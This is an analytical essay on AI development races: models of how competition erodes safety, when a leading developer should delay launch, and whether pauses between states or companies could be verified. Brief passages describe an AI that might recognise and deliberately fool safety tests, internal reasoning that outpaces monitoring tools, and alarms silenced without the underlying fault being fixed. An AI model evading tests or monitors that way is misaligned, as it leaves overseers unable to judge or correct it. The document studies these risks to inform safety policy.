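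Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose it more often. The data supported neither prediction, and people often chose unsafe even at 90%. The prize helps explain this, because a participant who chose unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win all 100 points with only a 10% chance of losing them.

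The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe after their rival had. When a participant was level in the race and had just chosen safe, their odds of choosing unsafe next were 80% to 90% higher if their rival had chosen unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had chosen safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which left out the participant's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so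 the results should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The setback also affected only the participant who took the risk, so anyone could avoid it by playing safe. A careful AI developer, however, cannot avoid a catastrophe that a careless rival causes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to competition than of how they treat a shared danger.

### If a disaster could be survived

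Races reduce safety even when a disaster is not final. In fact, a survivable disaster can make teams more reckless, because they have less to lose. To see this in the 2013 model, let a disaster be worth d to every team instead of 0. If no team knows any capabilities, the level of safety becomes:

s = μ(1 − d)/(en)

Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1.5 choose complete safety if a disaster is worth nothing to them. If it is worth half as much as success, they choose a safety level of 0.75 and accept a 25% chance of disaster.

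The same thing can happen to the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose the hazard is 12% a year, high enough to stop permanent racing in the earlier example. If each disaster took away only a third of a firm's future profits and the race then continued, the firm would act as though the hazard were 4%, which is too low for the firms to keep to a safe pace. Gan's developers would also accept less delay if a catastrophe left them with part of what they stood to gain.

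The single-shot premise therefore doesn't cause competitors to cut back on safety, and it gives developers who believe it a stronger reason to be careful. It matters because it determines whether people can recover from a failure. If they can survive and try again, a 25% chance of disaster on each of two independent attempts leaves about a 6% chance that both fail, and less if they learn from the first. If the first failure is final, the chance of permanent loss is 25%. None of these models includes learning from a disaster, which is the main advantage of surviving one.

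Survival would also change the reasoning of the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. If each firm lost 5 instead of 30 in a catastrophe in the earlier example, building AGI would be worth 5.5 to the winner, so firms would be racing for something they wanted.

### If the loser shared in a safe win

Sharing the benefits removes much of the reason to race in most of these models. In the 2013 model, sharing means an enmity of zero, so no team gains by overtaking a completely safe rival, and all of them can choose complete safety. In the five-firm example, a firm would gain nothing by joining the race if it received an equal share of a safe AGI either way.

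In Gan's model, sharing makes the prize a smaller part of what developers stand to gain. Halving that part, from 50% to 25%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the chance would be 12%, twice as high as under a common rule, because developers would still ignore the harm their speed might do to others.

Participants in the experiment would also have had less reason to take risks if each pair had always split the prize. With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a participant facing a safe rival would then have earned more on average by always choosing the safe option. At 10%, the extra points for each unsafe choice would still have been worth the risk.

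*Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that racing together becomes more profitable when a rival's progress does less damage to a firm's profits. In the earlier example, reducing β from 10% to 5% raises the lowest hazard at which the firms can keep to a safe pace from 5% to 7.5% a year. Less hostile competition could therefore make a safe pace harder to keep. The model doesn't cover firms that gain from a rival's success, because it assumes that a rival's progress always does some harm.

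How much a loser would actually share in the winner's gains depends partly on premise 1. If the winner gets only a large part of the market, its rivals can still sell their own products, and everyone may benefit from new medicines. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the losers get whatever it chooses to give them. A developer that expects this has good reason for high enmity, unless it trusts the winner.

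### If safety cost no speed

If precautions didn't lower a team's score, every team in the 2013 model would choose complete safety, however many rivals it had and however much it disliked them. Halving the cost of safety has the same effect as doubling μ, because only the size of capability differences relative to that cost matters in the model. For two teams with an enmity of 1, halving the cost reduces the chance of disaster from 25% to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, from 50% to 15% if each knows only its own, and from 52% to 30% if each knows both.

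This is the strongest argument for research that reduces what developers give up to align their systems, since it works even if rivals don't trust each other. But for it to work, developers have to give up less of whatever decides the race.

The firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe face the problem because they can't spend the same money on both safety and speed. The developers Gan describes face a harder version, because safety knowledge takes time to build up. Even if safety research used no extra computing power, a developer could reach a dangerous level of capability before the research was ready. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* could race without danger only if safety advanced as fast as they did.

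## Deciding when a leading developer should delay

As long as safety work takes time, a developer that is ahead has to decide whether a few more months of it are worth the risk of losing the lead. The race models solve for every competitor's choice at once, but a single leader can simplify the problem by assigning probabilities to what its rivals will do.

### When delay pays

Suppose the leader has an AI that could take over the world, and the first developer to launch such an AI settles the outcome for everyone. The leader's decision depends on five numbers:

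- p1 is the chance that its AI turns out to be aligned if it launches now.
- p2 is the same chance after a delay for more safety work.
- q is the chance that a rival launches first during the delay.
- r is the chance that the rival's AI turns out to be aligned.
- v is the worth of a rival's success to the leader, if its own success is worth 1.

Launching now is worth p1. If the leader delays, it has a 1 − q chance of staying ahead and then succeeds with probability p2. Otherwise the rival launches, which is worth r × v to the leader. Delay therefore pays if:

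(1 − q)p2 + qrv > p1

Take p1 = 0.60, p2 = 0.75, r = 0.40 and v = 0.80. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If q is 0.30, delay is worth 0.525 + 0.096 = 0.621, so it pays. If q is 0.40, delay is worth only 0.450 + 0.128 = 0.578, and the leader should launch. The balance lies near q = 0.35, which comes from (p2 − p1)/(p2 − rv). Changing the other numbers moves it a long way:

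| Change to the example | Delay pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| The rival is certain to fail (r = 0) | 20% |
| The rival is as careful as the leader (r = 0.60) | 56% |
| The leader values a rival's success as much as its own (v = 1) | 43% |
| Delay adds five percentage points instead of 15 (p2 = 0.65) | 15% |
| Everyone's chances are poor (p1 = 0.10, p2 = 0.25, r = 0.05) | 71% |

Four of the numbers are forecasts, but v depends on what the leader cares about. A member of the public might not mind which company succeeds. At q = 0.40, delay is worth 0.61 to that person and 0.578 to the company, so that person would want a delay that the company would reject, even if both agreed on every forecast.

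If the delay is shorter than the lead, q stays close to zero, but the developer has to know how long its lead is.

### The case for a careful leader staying ahead

A low r favors speed. If a careless developer is likely to win after a delay, the careful one may do more good by launching with a 60% chance of success than by waiting for 75%. The careful developer also has a reason to move fast earlier on, because a longer lead gives it more time for safety work at the end.

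*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list that Soares wrote in 2017 and published in 2022, opens with a demanding version of this view. According to the introduction, careless groups will by default destroy the world before careful ones can make it safe. To prevent this, some group must be highly safety-conscious, have enough resources to reach AGI more than a year ahead of the others, and keep its secrets well enough not to lose that lead at once.

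Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also finds it relatively attractive for a leader to spend its lead on precautions. Nobody has to set up a regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft student thesis, models how the size of the leader's lead could affect humanity's chance of survival. In the model, a developer with a large enough lead can choose the level of risk that is best for society and still win. With half that lead, it takes so much more risk that humanity's chance of survival falls from 67% to about 25%.

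These are reasons for a careful developer to have a long lead and then use it up by delaying launch. They are much weaker reasons for a leader to hurry all the way to launch. They also involve a much longer lead than today's companies usually have.

### Why a leader may be wrong to hurry

Each developer may believe it is the careful one. Suppose two companies each have a 60% chance of success now and a 75% chance after a delay, but each thinks the other's chance, r, is only 40%. With q at 0.40 and v at 0.80, each calculates that delay is worth 0.578, less than the 0.60 from launching now, so it prefers to launch. If they judged each other correctly, delay would be worth 0.642 and both would prefer to wait. A leader should therefore ask what its rival would say about r, and what evidence would persuade a neutral observer.

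Speeding up can also make the rival hurry, a tendency Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment. If the rival responds by cutting its own safety work, r might fall from 0.40 to 0.20. At q = 0.30, this lowers the value of delay from 0.621 to 0.573, so delay is no longer worthwhile, but only because the leader's speed helped create the careless rival that seems to justify it. Delaying might instead lead the rival to slow down. If that lowers q from 0.40 to 0.20, delay is worth 0.664.

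The third objection is that p1 may be very low. A leader with a 10% chance of success has little to lose, so if delay could raise that chance to 25%, it would be worthwhile even if a rival was more likely than not to overtake the leader. But a low p1 favours delay only if there is reason to think that the extra months would multiply the chance of success. If p1, p2 and r were all a sixth of their values in the first example, the break-even point would still be 35%, because only their proportions matter. Someone who thinks that no feasible delay would help much has little reason to care which developer leads, and more reason to want a limit that binds them all.

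### How a team can lose its lead without gaining safety

Time spent on safety does not always make an AI safer. Soares imagines a company that understands how to build AGI and could have its system rapidly improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. He then lists discoveries that might force the company to stop and rebuild large parts of the system:

- The developers want an alarm that sounds when the AI thinks about something dangerous. They cannot read its thoughts, or its internal language changes faster than their tools can follow.
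- They forbid it to think about deceiving people, and it can no longer ask them clarifying questions.
- They want it to consult people about important choices, but it asks far too many questions or far too few.
- Outsiders can easily trick or blackmail it, and protecting it takes many months.
- The plan for using the AI turns out to need something unsafe, such as detailed modelling of human psychology. The team chooses another plan and has to redesign the AI for it.

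In most of these cases the team has noticed the fault but loses its lead because a large, tangled system takes so long to repair. Suppose a company believes its AI has a 60% chance of success, finds a flaw that makes the true chance 20%, and spends four months getting back to 60%. If a rival had a 30% chance of overtaking it in that time, the delay was worth 0.516. That is much better than launching with the flaw, but the company has spent four months reaching the level of safety it thought it already had.

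The outcome could be worse if the team removes the signs of a problem but not its cause. Soares warns that the alarms will eventually stop going off even though the AI is no safer to run. The company then launches believing it has a 60% chance of success when the chance is actually 20%, and it has less of its lead left if it discovers the mistake.

The list doesn't show how often any of this would happen. Soares says he wrote down the first things that came to mind, and now finds the list narrow. He expects a more basic failure, in which the developers' tools show them that the AI wants to kill everyone but they have no idea how to change it. More time would help them only if it was enough to learn how. A leader can decide in advance what a delay should achieve, and check during the delay whether the work is raising p2.

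### How long to wait without a rival

Without a rival, q is zero, so by the inequality a developer should wait for as long as waiting keeps making the AI safer. The inequality leaves out what people lose by waiting.

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. His paper counts only the interests of people who are alive now. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying each year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch immediately or never, and a failure kills everyone, a launch with risk x lengthens the average life if:

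(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, and many people would find the second option monstrous.

A developer can usually wait for the risk to fall, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it should. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of the people alive now will die of other causes in that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life. That also costs two points. The benefit and the cost are almost equal, so the best delay is only eight months. Other starting points give these results:

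| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A leading developer should delay longest when the risk of misalignment is high and safety research reduces it slowly. A long delay is unnecessary if the research reduces the risk very quickly, and there is no reason to wait if it makes no progress.

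The eight-month result comes from a near tie, so it is sensitive to other assumptions. The best delay grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best delay is 1.1 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. A developer whose system starts with a 20% risk should then wait 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10.5%. Another year would lower it by only half a percentage point. If the risk starts at 5%, the developer should wait 3.6 months. Bostrom's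 advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before using it widely.

That advice depends on researchers being able to study the AGI safely before its launch, and on the leader still having time to pause when it reaches AGI. But running the AGI in a laboratory might already be the critical try. Even 3.6 months is more than twice the recent median lead on Epoch AI's index, and rushing towards AGI might not lengthen anyone's lead if every developer does it.

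A leader wouldn't know its starting risk, so Bostrom also works out what to do when tests give some information about it. The best plan is to launch sooner if the AI passes and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, this plan doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. In this model, the AI never deliberately fools the tests, but a real AI might recognise them.

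### How much risk economic growth would justify

Longer life is only one possible reason to hurry. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk a society should accept in order to become richer. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using the AI until:

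value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g/δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times yearly consumption. If AI adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is ten. The AI is worth using at first because six is less than ten. But people become less willing to risk their lives as they get richer, and society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

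How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only five, and society should not use the AI in any of these cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on them and on γ.

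When γ is 2, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. On the model's scale, today's American consumption is worth 6 and infinite consumption is worth 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-time risk of at most one in seven (about 14%). Jones finds that this caution largely disappears if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money. His model then comes closer to Bostrom's.

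Both of them expect people to disagree about the right amount of risk. Poor people have more to gain from growth, and old or seriously ill people cannot wait long for a cure. A healthy, prosperous 25-year-old has good reasons to prefer a longer delay. The people who decide may not be typical, and Jones (2025) wonders in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

### Counting future generations

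Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, which critics regard as a serious omission. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Another points out that counting only people's own life-years ignores ordinary people's wish for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse this view of ethics as the whole truth, and that he is examining a complicated question one part at a time.

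He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but some readers have taken it as a case for speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a defence of acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

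Counting future generations changes the answer because it changes what a delay puts at risk. People who die during a delay cannot benefit from a later launch, but humanity still can. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances this background risk against the risk from superintelligence. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly background risk.

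The effect is very large. Suppose again that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove the background risk. The first row below gives Bostrom's results, and the others apply Binder's rule to two illustrative levels of background risk:

| What people want to protect | Yearly risk while they wait | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
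|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive now | 2.5% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | 29 years | 38 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.01% | 51 years | 59 years |

Someone who cares about both would choose something in between. A higher background risk would shorten the wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thinks selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because some developers would then launch sooner.

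In Jones's simple model, by contrast, counting future generations doesn't change the decision. Stopping the AI would protect them from extinction but deprive them of extra wealth, so a larger future population increases the benefit and the loss in the same proportion. This result depends on the model's assumption that a society that stops using AI gives up the extra growth forever. If a delay only postponed that growth, future generations would lose little and could gain a much better chance of existing.

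But no leader could wait 29 years on its own. Even if its rivals had only a 10% chance of overtaking it each year, they would have about a 95% chance of doing so in that time.

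## Judging which agreements would loosen the trade-off

A leader that would soon be overtaken if it waited alone could wait longer if its rivals waited too. An agreement can help in three ways. It can reduce what a developer gains by arriving first, perhaps by promising the losers a share of the benefits. It can make waiting less risky by stopping rivals from using the time to overtake. And it can let each side see what the other is doing. That visibility is enough by itself only if each side would stop once it knew the other had stopped, and people disagree about whether states would.

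### Two states that can race or pause

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often say that racing is in a state's interest whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers, and a pausing state that wins has none. The rest depends on four variables:

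- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than defeat.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

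If both states do the same thing, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Take two level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both do the same, and a state that races alone has an 82% chance. If C = 3, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.33. If both pause, each can expect 0.50, so neither has a reason to break the pause. The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

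| A state's choice | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 3, rival pauses | C = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a state does better by copying its rival. Both can then keep to a pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so.

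The paper's appendix gives the exact conditions. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state is willing to pause alongside its rival if C ≥ 5.18L − 1, and to pause while its rival races if C ≥ 19.73L − 1. These two conditions produce four situations. The last column is for a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning.

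| Situation | What produces it | Level rivals | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | One state races whatever happens, and the other races in reply | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Problem of trust | Each state pauses only if the other does | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Laggard races while the leader pauses | The leader fears catastrophe more than defeat, and the laggard does not | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
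| Mutual restraint | One state pauses whatever happens, and the other pauses in reply | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A clear lead makes mutual restraint easier to reach, but it also lets a laggard exploit a cautious leader. A smaller prize helps in every case. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, level rivals can keep to a pause once C is above 0.8. Greater uncertainty, σ, also helps. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, each of two level rivals pauses whatever the other does once C is above 2.2.

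Some of this comes from generous assumptions. In the model, a pause always ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence, so two states that pause give up only speed. Real safety research might fail or take decades. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which state wins.

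The result depends most on C, and states act on their estimates of C. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising. They cite open letters, polls in which most Americans wanted a pause, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but polls don't measure how a government weighs extinction against defeat by a rival. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

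### Temptation or mistrust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a firmer conclusion, that a race is dangerous even for the leader. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this, as advocates of an American race believe. On those assumptions, a rival might attack the project, and very rapid progress could make the leader lose control of its AI. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions as easily as they could a foreign army.

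Katzke and Futerman argue that, given these dangers, a state that expected its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification doesn't need to be close to perfect.

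Roussel and colleagues' formulas are stricter. With level rivals and C = 3, a state needs to be about 48% confident that the other will pause, and with C = 1 no amount of confidence is enough. A trust problem is therefore possible in both papers, but Katzke and Futerman get it by assuming that a race is very bad for everyone who joins it. A government that puts the danger at a few per cent, or expects to win easily, may not share that assumption.

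Another of the paper's examples is closer to how a worried government might reason. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. But inspections that lowered the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even with no change in the technology.

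### Whether anyone could verify a pause

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would cheat. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would welcome a moratorium but thinks it would be very hard to arrange, especially if states lack reliable ways to check on each other. He also discusses a related plan in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and says the rewards for secrecy would be immense. Today's projects need large, conspicuous data centres, but he warns that this could change if a state were willing to sacrifice efficiency.

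Katzke and Futerman think the size of the data centres makes a secret project very difficult, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add protection. They also suggest that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. They expect this to matter less for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This seems optimistic, because the companies closest to superintelligence would presumably train it in the same data centres as their commercial models, and inspectors would have to judge what each training run was for.

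In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the sceptics are right that countries would be tempted to cheat on a pause, and asks how much inspection the pause would need. In his main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time, and ends up in the race if it is. If d is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2 on average. Once d reaches about 32%, cheating is worth no more than keeping to the pause.

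So inspectors could deter a tempted country even if they were far from certain to catch it. But they would be a poor safeguard if deterrence failed, because the country would have a 68% chance of succeeding, and a single success could be final.

Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan's follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower would at first need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret programme would catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI had improved. Inspectors would then have less than half the time to reach the same 32% chance of discovery, which would cost about twice as much.

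With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries would stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months. Other assumptions move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
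| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The last row is discouraging, because nearly equal rivals have the most reason to want an agreement. Halving the cost of inspection would let the pause in that row begin. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, close to the gap in the main example. These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs, but they do suggest that the cost of inspection must fall before a pause of several years can begin, such as the one between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

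Greater danger can weaken an agreement in this model. The agreement relies on the threat that a country will restart its own programme if it discovers cheating. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as it does in Gan's scenario for two countries at full speed, the leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows it. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses. In Gan's example, the threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

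### What companies could agree on

An agreement among companies in one country would be easier to inspect. Gan's model of three competing companies, which face a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, allows a comparison of several kinds:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 75% |
| Every company spends 10% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 68% |
| One company slows to the pace of the best common rule | 57% |
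| Every company spends 25% on safety | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay completion by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no deadline | 6% |
| Every company publishes its capability findings at once | 6% |

When one company slows down, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on capability only from 50% to 35%. The industry gets about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, and the careful company bears most of the burden. Rivals might even speed up in response to a smaller slowdown if the prize for leading the market were small compared with what each company would keep anyway. A promise by all three to slow down would need enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

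Companies cancel out part of the benefit of required safety spending by racing harder, and they would do the same if safety research improved. If each month of research produced a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the companies would speed up and bring it back up to 66%.

Open publication works in the model because it removes both reasons to hurry. A company cannot get ahead if its rivals receive every discovery immediately. Its research also moves the whole industry forward, so it has to consider the full danger of its speed. Gan calls this an ideal. A company that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept some research private would have a reason to rush that part. Published discoveries would also reach foreign developers, whom this model leaves out. Publicly disclosing how much a company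 spends on safety is a different policy, because it gives rivals nothing they can use.

A common rule has practical problems. Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, and Gan suggests that the law should distinguish standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output. Foreign rivals are a larger problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a foreign follower overtakes an industry that obeys the 6% rule after about 14 months. With such a follower, some domestic rules do more harm than good. A cap on each month's risk makes the leading country's own AI safer but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when the follower's very capable and poorly secured system can catch up. A steadier rule, which devotes 5% of computing power to capability and 25% to safety throughout, lowers that chance to 41%.

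### Changing the price of computing power

A government could also influence a race without setting a speed limit, by changing the price of computing power, for example with a tax on chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this with a model of competing developers. In the model, if the developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if performance scales faster than safety as they use more resources, because buying less computing power then reduces their performance more than their safety. If safety scales faster, the tax makes the race more dangerous.

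A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as a government likes. This fits the older result that a team far ahead of its rivals can be completely safe and still win. But the subsidy also concentrates power in one company, and if that company has misjudged its AI, nobody else is close enough to help.

Smaller subsidies are riskier. Helping the more productive developer often improves safety more than helping the others, and it is typically also better to help a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its competitors do. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more productive, or somewhat more worried about safety, can often make things worse. A government would therefore have to know how large the difference was, and every company has a reason to exaggerate its caution.

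### Pledges and talks in 2026

Companies and governments made several commitments in 2026. None of them resembles a common rule.

| Step | Whom it covers | Whether it binds | Whether it limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Anthropic | Only as a policy that the company can rewrite | Only if Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Promise to admit outside evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | No, it is a public promise | No |
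| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | Six companies | No, it is voluntary and has no penalties | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Two governments | No limits to enforce | No |

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. In Gan's model, this change reduces safety less than it seems to, because one company's restraint achieves little. But the change also makes Anthropic least likely to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. The median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so the condition might rarely be met.

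In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Admitting evaluators improves what outsiders know, but the step that would change the incentive to hurry is industry coordination, which no company can undertake alone.

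Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan expects the accord to lower risk somewhat if the audits lead companies to do more or better safety work. He expects it not to slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before by speeding up. The text allows that laws might later make these steps compulsory, but a law that only copied them would have the same limitation. Gan's model cannot measure how well the audits would work, and a good auditor might find a fault that stopped a launch.

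Four days earlier, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported that the two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. How much such talks can achieve depends on which of the four situations the governments are in. If each government would pause once it trusted the other, a channel that prevented one false alarm could help a great deal. If each would race anyway, the talks would help only if they led to inspections and a limit.

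### Those who reject a slowdown

The main argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute also pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for a prohibition. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has said whoever wins AI wins, and CBS News quoted him in September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

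Mark Zuckerberg has a more limited objection. ETV Bharat reported that he considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On this view, companies can judge for themselves when to wait. That works for faults that a company notices and that would hurt its business, but it does less to reduce the danger that the company's speed creates for everyone else, which racing companies ignore in Gan's model.

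The argument about China is a strong objection to a limit that binds only American companies, and Gan's figures for domestic rules support it. It is weaker against a limit that binds both countries, because the think tank assumes in its warning that China continues. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start.

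Zuckerberg also wants measures that "slow geopolitical rivals", and some of these could make a later agreement easier to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, for instance because of better security against theft, it takes about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader could then pause for longer on its own, and inspectors would have more time to discover a secret programme.
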